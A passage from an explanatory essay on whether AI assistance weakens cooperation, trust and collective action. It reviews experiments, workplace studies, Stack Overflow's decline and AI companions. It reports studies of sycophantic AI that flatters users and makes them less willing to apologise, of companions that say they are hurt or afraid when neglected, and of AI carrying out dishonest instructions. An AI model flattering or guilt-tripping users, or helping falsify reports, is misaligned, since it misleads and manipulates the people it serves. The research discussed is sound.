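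One explanation is that trust in strangers never depended on people needing their neighbours. People trust strangers when they are secure, when courts and officials treat them fairly, and when they grew up among others who trusted strangers. AI that replaced neighbours' help would then not in itself weaken trust, and if it made people richer and safer, they might trust each other more.

The other explanation is that people came to depend on strangers instead of neighbours. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, made a similar argument in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He thought that people in simple societies held together because they were alike, and that people in modern ones hold together because they are different. A baker needs a doctor to treat her pneumonia, and the doctor needs someone to bake his bread, so they depend on each other like organs in a body.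 Durkheim didn't think trade was enough by itself, because contracts work only where people share rules about what is fair. On this account, modern people depend on others more than villagers did, but the people they depend on are strangers. If AI replaced these strangers too, it would remove a dependence on other people that markets and welfare states had left in place.

Both explanations fit nearly all the evidence in this section, because people who needed their neighbours less almost always needed strangers more. The two explanations predict different outcomes only where people come to need almost nobody.

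| What changes | If the loss of personal dependence is harmless | If dependence on strangers took its place |
|---|---|---|
| People buy from strangers what neighbours used to give | Trust in strangers holds or rises | Trust in strangers holds or rises |
| A household becomes comfortable and self-sufficient | Its trust holds | Its trust falls |
| People live well on money that nobody's work for others brings in | Their trust holds | Their trust falls somewhat, since they still need sellers but nobody needs their work |
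| AI replaces both neighbours and paid strangers | Trust holds | Trust falls |

An experiment with 522 students in Innsbruck comes close to the case of the self-sufficient household. In *Mean Markets or Kind Commerce?*, Dufwenberg, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues (2021) put students in groups of four and gave each two numbered locks and two numbered keys, which were worth money only in matching pairs. Some already had both pairs and needed nobody, some had to swap a key with one partner, and the rest had to buy and sell keys within the group without knowing who had which. If everyone agreed to trade, as nearly all did, each student ended up with 100 tokens in every version.

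Each student then decided how much of another 90 tokens to share equally with the other three. The self-sufficient students and those who had swapped with one partner gave each of the others about 12 tokens, while those who had bought and sold gave nearly 15. Everyone had earned the same, so wealth can't explain the difference. When students could give different amounts to different people, those who had swapped favoured their old partner, much as the Greenlandic hunters favoured their own village.

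This result is modest evidence for Durkheim, because students who were equally well off were less generous if they had needed nobody. The difference passed the usual test of statistical significance but not the stricter one the researchers also applied, and they had wrongly predicted that swapping would raise overall giving as well. The session took about ten minutes, and the extra generosity went to people in the same trading group. In the theory that Dufwenberg and colleagues were testing, people repay kindness only to those they have traded with, so a person who got the missing key from a machine would have nobody to repay.

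The field studies weakly support the same conclusion. In Henrich's dictator game, people in communities that bought more of their food were more generous, but richer players weren't, as they should have been if security and wealth made people fair to strangers. The difference between Greenland's hunters and nurses also remained after adjustment for income. However, these studies can't separate the effect of needing strangers from the effect of meeting them often and learning how to behave. If the effect comes from practice, people could keep practising in sports clubs and on juries without needing anybody's services.

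Wealthy oil exporters are an imperfect test of whether trust depends on mutual need. Oil can pay for things that citizens would otherwise have to earn by working for one another, but they still buy food, medical care and building work from strangers, many of them migrants. Rulers with oil money also need taxpayers less, so a lack of trust might reflect bad government instead of a lack of mutual need. Lottery winners would be a cleaner test, since chance decides who wins. If their trust stayed the same for years after they stopped working, that would be only weak evidence against Durkheim. A winner still lives among people who need each other and probably keeps their habits, whereas widespread AI could change the neighbours as well.

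## What does AI assistance do to cooperation between people in experiments?

Researchers can study what happens when people need each other less, without waiting for lottery wins or oil money, by giving an AI assistant to some pairs of people and not to others. Because they choose the pairs at random, they can be fairly sure that the assistant caused any difference in how people treated each other. However, they can do this only for small tasks and short periods.

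### Cars that swerve by themselves

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) studied simple automation of a kind that many ordinary cars already have, not a chatbot. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet, each looking through a camera on their own car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road. Drivers could earn up to $1.50 a round by reaching the far end quickly, and leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds together.

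Game theorists call this the chicken game. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 to a driver, swerving reduces that by 4, and a crash leaves both drivers with nothing. If neither driver has given way, automatic steering swerves both cars at the last moment, which reduces each driver's payoff by 3.

| Your choice | The other driver swerves | The other goes straight, no steering help | The other goes straight, with steering help |
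|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Swerve | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without steering help, your best choice depends on what the other driver does. If you expect them to go straight, swerving is better, because earning 6 is better than crashing. Over many rounds, you both do best by taking turns, which earns each of you an average of (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 per round. But one of you has to give way first and hope that the other does the same next time.

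With steering help, going straight earns a driver more whatever the other driver does. Both drivers then go straight and earn 7, although they could have earned 8 by taking turns. Shirado and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person gains by being selfish but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The label fits only loosely, because two cooperators in a standard prisoner's dilemma do better than two selfish players, whereas two drivers who both swerve here get only 6. The loss exists only relative to taking turns, and there would be no loss if the automatic swerve cost less than 2.

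Drivers responded much as the table predicts. Among pairs who couldn't communicate, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds under manual control and in 4.7% with automatic steering. The other half of the pairs could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". This helped manual drivers start taking turns but made no difference to those with automatic steering.

| Help that both drivers had | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages |
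|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Shirado and colleagues also scored how much road each driver gave up for the other. By this measure, people drove purely in their own interest 13.6% of the time under manual control and 79.3% with automatic steering.

Automatic braking, by contrast, stopped the car once, a short distance from the obstacle, and left the driver to decide what to do next. Among pairs without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. The cars approached each other more slowly, which gave people time to see what the other driver meant to do.

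Automatic steering reduced crashes and raised earnings, from about 56 cents a round to 65 among pairs who could send messages. Drivers with steering help stopped taking turns because they no longer needed to. They still earned more than the manual drivers who had managed to take turns.

The results for cars with both systems are more worrying. These cars stopped before an obstacle, and if the driver pressed on, they slowed down by 75% and then swerved. This made going straight at the other car worse for the driver than swerving, so taking turns was again the best strategy. Yet among drivers who could send messages, those in these cars took turns only about a fifth as often as those driving manually. The assistance had removed the danger of a head-on crash, which had forced drivers to cooperate, but it hadn't replaced the benefits of cooperating. An AI that shields people from the worst results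 of not cooperating could have the same effect elsewhere.

Pairs who lost their steering help after five rounds didn't start giving way noticeably more often, while pairs who gained the help halfway through stopped giving way almost at once. Five rounds may have been too few for a new habit to form. Each condition also had only 15 pairs, or 150 rounds in total, so a turn-taking rate of 24.7% means 37 rounds, and a few pairs who started taking turns early can change the rate a lot.

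A second experiment, with 120 pairs, supports the main result (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*). Half the pairs drove real miniature cars and half drove virtual ones. Without steering help, pairs took turns in 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds, depending on whether the cars were real and whether the drivers could send messages. None of the 60 pairs with steering help took turns. As in the first experiment, crashes fell and earnings rose.

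Purely self-interested driving rose from 19.4% to 66.6%, but the scoring exaggerates the change in attitude. An automatic swerve did not count as a concession, so drivers who let the machine steer were scored as self-interested even though their cars left the road too. Drivers' written comments afterwards are better evidence that their attitudes differed. One who had steering help "wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while a driver without it wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

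### Helping people decide or deciding for them

Shirado and colleagues explain the contrast between automatic braking and automatic steering by arguing that braking supports the driver's decision, while steering replaces it. The second driving experiment didn't test braking, and experiments with other tasks suggest it is too simple to conclude from this explanation that designers can protect cooperation by building AI that advises people and leaves the choice to them.

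Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides, but players didn't know each other's values. Every group played three games, with the same AI model in a different role each time. It suggested moves in one game, commented on players' draft moves in another, and could make moves for players in the third.

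In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI had captured about 54% of the possible gains. Letting the AI make moves added about eight percentage points, while suggestions added less than one and comments less than three. The eight-point gain could be luck, since its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons. Still, the support-or-replace rule predicts the opposite order, and none of these results support that prediction. The AI's offers tended to be better than people's own, but players who received them as suggestions often changed or ignored them. Offers that people made themselves also created more value in games where other players could let the AI move for them. Players still preferred the version that gave suggestions, by 44% to 19%, and many said they liked keeping control.

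Handing over decisions to artificial agents has also helped groups avoid a shared disaster. In a collective-risk game, players pay into a common account and are likely to lose their remaining money if the group misses its target. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that 66.7% of groups reached the target when people played directly, compared with 86.7% when each player chose a simple programmed agent to play for them. People avoided very greedy agents. But payoffs became more unequal, with some members of successful groups paying much more than others.

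A likely reason for this success is that programmed agents don't contribute less after a failure. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* reports a related experiment in which people who had played directly and failed contributed very little when the same group played again. Groups that had used agents behaved much the same whether they had succeeded or failed before. This helps a group that failed through bad luck or confusion. But people also withhold contributions to punish members who don't contribute, and an agent that keeps contributing lets those members keep free-riding. Delegation could therefore improve collective action while weakening norm enforcement, whereas people who worry about AI usually expect both to decline together.

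Whether the machine lets people do without each other's agreement seems to matter more than who makes the decision. With automatic steering, a driver could get past the other car whatever the other person did, so the help worked like a better outside option. In the chip game, nobody could gain anything unless another player accepted a trade, so a better negotiator helped both sides by making cooperation more productive, as with the two translators. Most AI assistants can help in both ways. An engineer can use one to avoid asking a colleague for help, or to write that colleague a clearer request.

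### When a machine acts for someone else

Players in the chip game couldn't see who was using AI. That may have helped, because people often treat someone worse when they know a machine is deciding for that person.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports on five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decision. That player still received the money, so anyone who exploited the AI was taking from a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% of participants cooperated when the other player made the decision and 49% when ChatGPT did. In a trust game, 74% trusted a human's decision and 62% trusted ChatGPT's. Participants also behaved worse when the other player had answered questions about their own personality so that ChatGPT could decide as they would.

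The design may have exaggerated the gap compared with everyday life. Participants answered separately for a human decision-maker and for ChatGPT, and asking for both answers suggests that they should differ. Two other results are reassuring. Participants who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding cooperated as much as those who knew it was a person. Participants were also no less generous when the other player had chosen to hand over the decision than when it was handed over at random. So people seem to react more to the machine itself than to the other person's choice to use it.

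Participants handed over 38% of their decisions to AI when the other side would know and 41% when it wouldn't. That gives people a mild reason to hide their use of AI. If hidden use became common, nobody could be sure how much of a message or an offer reflected what the sender wanted.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of being labelled as AI by having humans make every decision. They put 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two members could make a deal without the third. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human. The others sometimes left them out, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in deals that included them. Telling participants that the AI was acting for a human hardly changed the gap, which was about 16 pence a round without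 that information and 15 pence with it.

These experiments suggest that AI could weaken cooperation even among people who need each other as much as before. If two neighbours let their AI assistants settle a dispute over a fence, they still have to live side by side, but each deals with a machine and may think less about the other neighbour.

The effect may be weaker for norm enforcement. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people apply different standards to language models that act for someone, but don't object when a model enforces fairness, for example by rejecting a low offer. So people might let machines do some of the unpleasant work of confronting rule-breakers. But machines can also help people break rules. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* points out that an AI may carry out dishonest instructions that a human helper would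 refuse. This could remove a safeguard, since a manager who wants to falsify a safety report currently needs a willing colleague.

### Groups with a machine in them

People don't always cooperate less when a machine is involved. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one computer program. In each round, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 tokens to each member. The contributor lost 0.625 tokens, while the group gained 0.5.

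Some groups thought that the fourth member was human, and others knew it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to how much people contributed or to whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. A further test ruled out an effect on contributions larger than five tokens. People gave about as much when the program never contributed as when it contributed everything.

A group with one AI member therefore needn't become less cooperative. But participants saw only the total in the pot, not what each player had given, whereas people in Dvorak's games and in the group bargaining knew which decision or player they were responding to. Participants in the pot game also had no way to punish anyone, so the experiment tested whether people follow a norm, not whether they enforce it. Mutzner and colleagues discuss another experiment in which people who believed that all their partners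 were machines did cooperate less, and only a combination of rewards and punishments eliminated the difference.

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), AI assistants chatted with participants and encouraged them to pledge more to their group. This raised pledges and the groups' success rate more than a fixed message did, especially after longer chats, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. According to the paper, the same technique could also damage a group if somebody designed the assistant to do so.

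Talking also increases cooperation between people and machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes 234 people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. They cooperated 49% of the time without communication and 84% of the time when they could chat before play began. With chat, they cooperated no less with the AI than others did with a human. However, people tended to match what a human partner did and to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. The AI rarely cheated first, so they had little need to watch it. People who spend much of their time with partners this reliable may get less practice at noticing and responding when someone takes advantage of them. This is speculation, since nobody in the experiment played with a human after playing with the AI.

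### Flattery and apologies

Cooperation also depends on people repairing relationships after a quarrel, and AI advice can affect whether they try. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). Sycophantic AI flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

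The 11 AI models that Cheng and colleagues tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the three experiments, such approval made people 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also liked the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to use it again, which gives companies little reason to change it.

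These experiments test the effects of flattery, not whether people cooperate less when AI replaces their friends. No participant came to need other people less. In the second experiment, approval had much the same effect on participants who believed a person had written the reply, so a friend who always takes your side could do the same damage. AI makes the problem worse mainly if it flatters people more than their friends do and they ask it more often.

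The size of the effect is also uncertain because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison. They compared approving replies with disapproving ones because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering AI were no more likely than the others to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's point of view. Both results can be right, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

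Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment, much longer than most in this field. Participants discussed personal matters with an AI every other day, while a control group did not. The whole study had 1,364 participants. Those with a flattering AI ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Because both of these groups had an AI, the comparison can't show whether having one changes how people feel about their friends. Those with the flattering AI were also almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people. If flattery gradually drives people apart, three weeks was too short for that to change how they spent their time.

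### From minutes to years

No experiment has come close to creating the situation that worries people about AI, in which people's need for each other has been falling for years and in many parts of life at once. Ten rounds in the driving game lasted five minutes at most, the pot game and its surveys took 17 minutes on average, and the three trading games took just under an hour. The participants were mostly strangers who would never meet again. The AI changed how much they needed each other for one small task, but not whether they needed their friends, employers or neighbours.

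Short experiments could make AI look less harmful than it is, because participants arrive with habits from a lifetime of needing others. One driver in the 2025 experiment explained letting the other car go first by saying, "I am courteous in real life." People who grew up with cars that steer themselves out of danger might not have that habit.

The experiments could also overstate how much AI assistance weakens cooperation. In daily life people can talk freely, hear about each other's reputations and choose whom to deal with, while the drivers could send only two fixed messages and couldn't change partners. Drivers who had stopped giving way might start again after a week of frustration with each other. People may also react less to machines as they get used to them, although participants in Dvorak's experiment who had already used ChatGPT treated it no better than those who hadn't.

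A better test would be to give AI assistants to randomly chosen offices or housing estates for several years and record who still asked whom for help, who came to meetings and who complained when someone broke a rule. Researchers ran a similar experiment with microfinance in India. It will be harder with AI, because almost anyone who wants an assistant can already have one, and few people would agree to go without one to be in a control group.

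## Are people already turning to AI instead of to each other?

Figures on AI use count together the questions people would otherwise have asked a colleague and those they would never have asked one, but only the first kind replaces human contact. In the staff interviews at Anthropic, one employee reported asking "way more questions" than before and taking 80% to 90% of them to Claude. Suppose this person used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If they now ask 40 in total and take 85% to Claude, colleagues still get six. If they ask only 15, colleagues get about two.

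### Colleagues

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Employees now asked Claude first when they had questions they once took to colleagues. Besides the employee who found it sad to "need" people less, a senior engineer missed having junior staff come with questions. The engineer granted, though, that the junior staff now got better answers and learned faster. Another employee disliked how often people replied "have you asked Claude?" But about half reported no change in how their team worked together, and one was glad not to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time.

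These people work for a company that makes AI, so they may not be typical. Developers elsewhere give similarly mixed accounts. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) studied small and medium-sized Italian firms. One developer found discussions with colleagues more useful after exploring the topic with an AI, while others worried that people would stop asking more experienced colleagues. Participants in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026) reported less contact with peers and weaker mentoring.

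AI is also starting to let people do work they used to need specialists for. Daniel Deceuster, a marketing director at an American nonprofit, used to message a designer when he needed a rectangular logo made square, and met with engineers when he wanted a new dashboard. Now he asks Claude or ChatGPT. In Westfield's *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026), which reprints a Business Insider article, he estimates that he deals with colleagues about half as much as before. Needing specialists less may matter more than asking colleagues fewer questions, because being unable to do each other's work can give people a reason to cooperate, as it gave Hindus and Muslims in India's medieval ports a reason to keep the peace.

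These are people's impressions of their own working lives. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI causes people to ask each other for less help. In the study, 248 American office workers each read up to ten short scenarios in which they had just done a task for a presentation due that day, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They then rated how much they would want a colleague's feedback on the task. AI lowered the average rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but the effect depended on the task.

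| Task in the scenario | Fall in wish for a colleague's help when AI was involved |
|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | 0.41 |
| Checking the work | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Looking up information | 0.12 (could be chance) |

It made no detectable difference whether the AI had helped with the task or done all of it. Like the chip-trading game, this counts against the idea that cooperation is safe as long as AI only assists people. Ratings were about 0.31 points higher when people used the AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it at work, than when they used it privately. Half of the AI scenarios were of each kind, so the average fall of 0.24 means a fall of roughly 0.09 for visible use and 0.39 for private use. Participants explained that colleagues in a shared workspace would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve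 the problem themselves.

These are predictions about imaginary colleagues, made by people who already used AI at work at least a few times a week. Field experiments, which measure behaviour, have so far given less cause for concern.

Microsoft ran the largest of these experiments between September 2023 and October 2024. In it, 66 large firms gave Microsoft's new AI tool, Copilot, to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Less time on email needn't mean less contact. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a closely related paper, finds that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster.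 Time in meetings rose significantly in as many firms as it fell.

Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email and in meetings but not what they said, so the experiment can't show whether anyone stopped asking for help. The typical worker also had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the experiment would miss effects that appear only when many people change their behavior. In the Indian villages, for example, people who had no use for the loans probably lost ties because so many others stopped coming to the square.

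A second field experiment found that AI increased contact. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* covers 316 employees of a European technology services firm. The researchers randomly chose which of 42 teams would get an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own information. After three months, the people who had it were more central in the firm's networks than those who didn't, meaning that they had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often, even though such a tool should be a good substitute for asking colleagues. The researchers had predicted this because they expected AI to free up time for collaboration and make its users more useful to consult. An earlier account of the same experiment, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, reports that technical support staff gained more than sales staff as sources of knowledge.

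This is the best evidence that AI needn't drive colleagues apart, though it comes from one firm over three months. It fits the earlier calculation about the two translators, in which AI strengthened cooperation if it made working together more productive. It doesn't contradict the result of Chow and colleagues, who asked only about help with a task that an AI had just worked on. A saleswoman might stop asking technical support small questions and spend the hour she saves planning a project with them.

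In both field experiments, the firms kept their teams and jobs much as they were. That may not last. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) found that individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on product-development problems at Procter & Gamble. In the journal version, 791 professionals each spent a full working day on real problems from their own units. People also reported more positive emotions when they worked with AI, which suggests that it can fill part of a teammate's social role. A manager who reads this might give one person a job that two used to share. Peter Pang, a co-founder of an AI company, has already reorganised its work so that AI agents do most of it. According to Westfield, managing people used to take 60% of his time and now takes about 10%. He says he gets on better with his engineers because they argue less.

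### Lonelier and more helpful

Researchers have measured contact between colleagues much more often than trust, and their findings on trust are inconsistent. Westfield reports that at the technology company Cisco, the most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did. According to Cisco's own account of its research, AI users are more engaged and stay with the company longer, and people who choose to come into the office at least three days a week are more likely to use AI. Gensler's *The Human Side of AI*, based on the office-design firm's 2026 survey, finds that heavy users are more likely than late adopters to report meaningful friendships at work. These are all correlations, and people who already distrust their team may prefer to ask a machine.

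Surveys that ask whom people trust more are even harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that 67% of top AI users trust AI more than their coworkers. Those users may still trust their coworkers as much as they did before, just as a person can trust a calculator more than a friend to multiply two numbers without trusting the friend any less.

Losing contact may even make people more helpful. Tang and colleagues (2023) found that employees who worked with AI more often were lonelier, slept worse and drank more alcohol. They also felt a stronger need for company, which led them to help their coworkers more. If loneliness makes people seek company, much as hunger makes them seek food, employees who no longer need to ask for help may regain some of the lost contact by offering help. But this works only if lonely people turn to other people, and an AI that is good company could remove their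 reason to do so.

Better evidence on these questions may be coming. In June 2026, a Georgetown University researcher registered a randomised trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, to study how AI affects the way colleagues work together.

### Strangers who answer questions

When one colleague helps another, usually only the two of them learn anything. On Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, an answer stays up for anyone who later has the same problem. Unpaid volunteers write the answers, so the site is a small example of collective action. A programmer who asks an AI instead gets a private answer that others with the same problem can't find.

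Programmers began turning to AI instead of each other soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months, relative to Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. ChatGPT therefore probably caused much of the fall. Experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers, and the average quality of posts didn't change noticeably, so the site was losing more than beginners' questions.

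In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also from 2024, Burtch, Lee and Chen found a similar fall on Stack Overflow, but no sign of one in developer communities on Reddit, a general discussion site. They suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities, where people also swap opinions, jokes and complaints. Stack Overflow discourages small talk, and they found that its newer members, who had fewer ties to the community, were the most likely to leave. The two studies disagree about who left, but both show AI replacing contact between people who came mainly for answers.

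Friendly communities may still be vulnerable. The comparison with Reddit ended in March 2023, and AI models have become far more capable since then. A forum can also gradually lose questions while its regulars keep chatting, and newcomers who never post a first question don't become regulars.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who fix faults and review changes that others suggest. Many earn something from being known, for example by selling support or paid extras to people who visit their websites. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a January 2026 paper by Koren, Békés and colleagues, models what happens when AI agents choose and assemble this software for users. Users benefit from the code but may never read its documentation, report a fault or learn who wrote it.

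In the model, AI makes software easier to build, which by itself leaves everybody better off. But if maintainers earn money only through direct contact with users, fewer of them find it worthwhile to share their work. The supply and quality of free software then fall, and people can end up worse off even though AI has made them more productive. As in Kranton's model of markets and favours, each person makes a sensible choice and the result is bad for everybody. However, this conclusion depends on how maintainers get paid, and companies that rely on the software could pay them directly.

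The case also shows that contact can fall while dependence stays the same or grows. Someone who builds an app with an AI may rely on hundreds of maintainers without knowing they exist, and so won't think to help them.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* extends the concern from software to knowledge in general. People often add to a society's knowledge as a by-product of learning something themselves, such as when they solve a problem and post the solution. If AI saves them the effort of learning, they may contribute less. The paper presents this as researchers' speculation, but Stack Overflow is an example of how it could happen.

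We can't tell from this whether programmers now trust strangers less. Still, answering questions for free is closer to civic activity than sending email to colleagues, so the fall in activity on Stack Overflow is some direct evidence that AI can reduce collective action. It is less clear whether people who stop answering questions online become less likely to campaign or volunteer, or whether they spend the saved time on something just as useful to others.

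### Friends and companions

Many young people use AI for advice and company. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in November 2026 in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. The other 7% could account for at most 7 of the 33 percentage points, so at least 26 in every 33 companion users, or nearly 80%, also had such a friendship.

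AI hasn't replaced friends for most of these young people, but it may have replaced some of what friends do. Someone can keep a close friend but stop asking her about exams or a row with a parent, and a count of friendships wouldn't show the change. In the Gallup survey, those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but that may be because lonely people have more reason to look for an artificial friend.

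Adults do much the same. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes a study in which 74% of employees had used AI for at least one kind of personal or social support. Anthropic (2026) finds that the personal share of conversations with Claude rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support. The share would also rise if people only worked less at weekends, so it doesn't by itself show that people turn to Claude when they have time for friends. If 35 of 100 weekday conversations are personal and the other 65 drop to 35 on Saturday, half of Saturday's conversations are personal even though the number of personal conversations hasn't changed.

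Randomised studies can separate the effects of AI companions from differences in who uses them, at least over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each session. The researchers measured how people felt, so the results don't show whether they called their friends less afterwards.

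Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI looked at this more directly in a four-week experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, also published in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day and randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. Participants who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But they chose how much time to spend, and everyone used ChatGPT, so the study can't show that the chatbot made them withdraw. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a control group in their three-week experiment, and they found no fall in time spent with others.

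On this evidence, AI companions mostly add to people's social lives in the short run and sometimes replace part of them. The effect probably depends on what someone's social life was like before. *Alignment Myopia* describes research in which AI companions improved the well-being of people with a moderate number of social ties, but it also warns of dependence and withdrawal. The average effect could look harmless even if a minority, perhaps those with the fewest people to turn to, became more isolated.

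AI companions can also make people feel needed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites reports of guilt among people who deleted or neglected a companion on the app Replika, and of companions that said they were hurt or afraid at the prospect. One user worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Concern for a human friend can lead to practical help, such as a lift to hospital, but directing it at software helps nobody and may leave a person with less time and patience for people who need help.

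These companion studies measured loneliness, well-being and time spent with others, not trust in strangers, voting or volunteering. The claim that effects on private life carry over to politics therefore rests on argument. *Alignment Myopia* points out that people have often responded to a crisis by grieving or getting angry together, and that this shared emotion can push them to act. It suggests that AI could weaken that push by helping each person to cope alone. If a town is about to lose its hospital, a resident who complains to a chatbot may feel calmer, but her neighbours won't learn that she is as angry as they are. But she might also ask the chatbot how to organise a petition, and then she would need her neighbours' signatures.

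## Which parts of governing AI rely on people needing one another?

A petition to save a hospital needs neighbours willing to sign it and a politician with some reason to care who signed, such as wanting their votes. Most of the evidence so far has been about the neighbours' willingness, not their leverage over the politician. Leaving aside agreements between states, four kinds of group constrain AI, and they rely on willingness and leverage in different ways.

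| Group | What it can do about AI | Where it needs willingness | Where it needs leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Object, leak, refuse work or leave | Somebody has to take a personal risk, and colleagues have to back them | The company has to lose something when they go |
| Other workers and unions | Strike or bargain over how employers use AI | Members have to hold out together | Employers have to need their work |
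| Voters and campaign groups | Elect, remove and lobby politicians | People have to give time and money for benefits that everyone shares | Politicians have to need votes |
| Regulators and courts | Inspect, fine and award damages | Witnesses and complainants have to come forward | Mostly the force of law, for as long as governments uphold it |

### When researchers threaten to leave

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had, though not in a way that helped oversight. The company's board, which answered to a charitable mission instead of investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board had gone.

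OpenAI was worth little without the people who built its models, which gave them leverage. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to quit believable. They also depended on one another, because many hoped to sell shares that would lose much of their value if their colleagues left. All this made them very good at acting together, and they used that ability to overrule the board, whose job was to restrain the company.

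Staff can also use their leverage to restrain their employer. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, so the protest did not stop the military from getting the analysis.

By late 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. Those with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic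 said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed out that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

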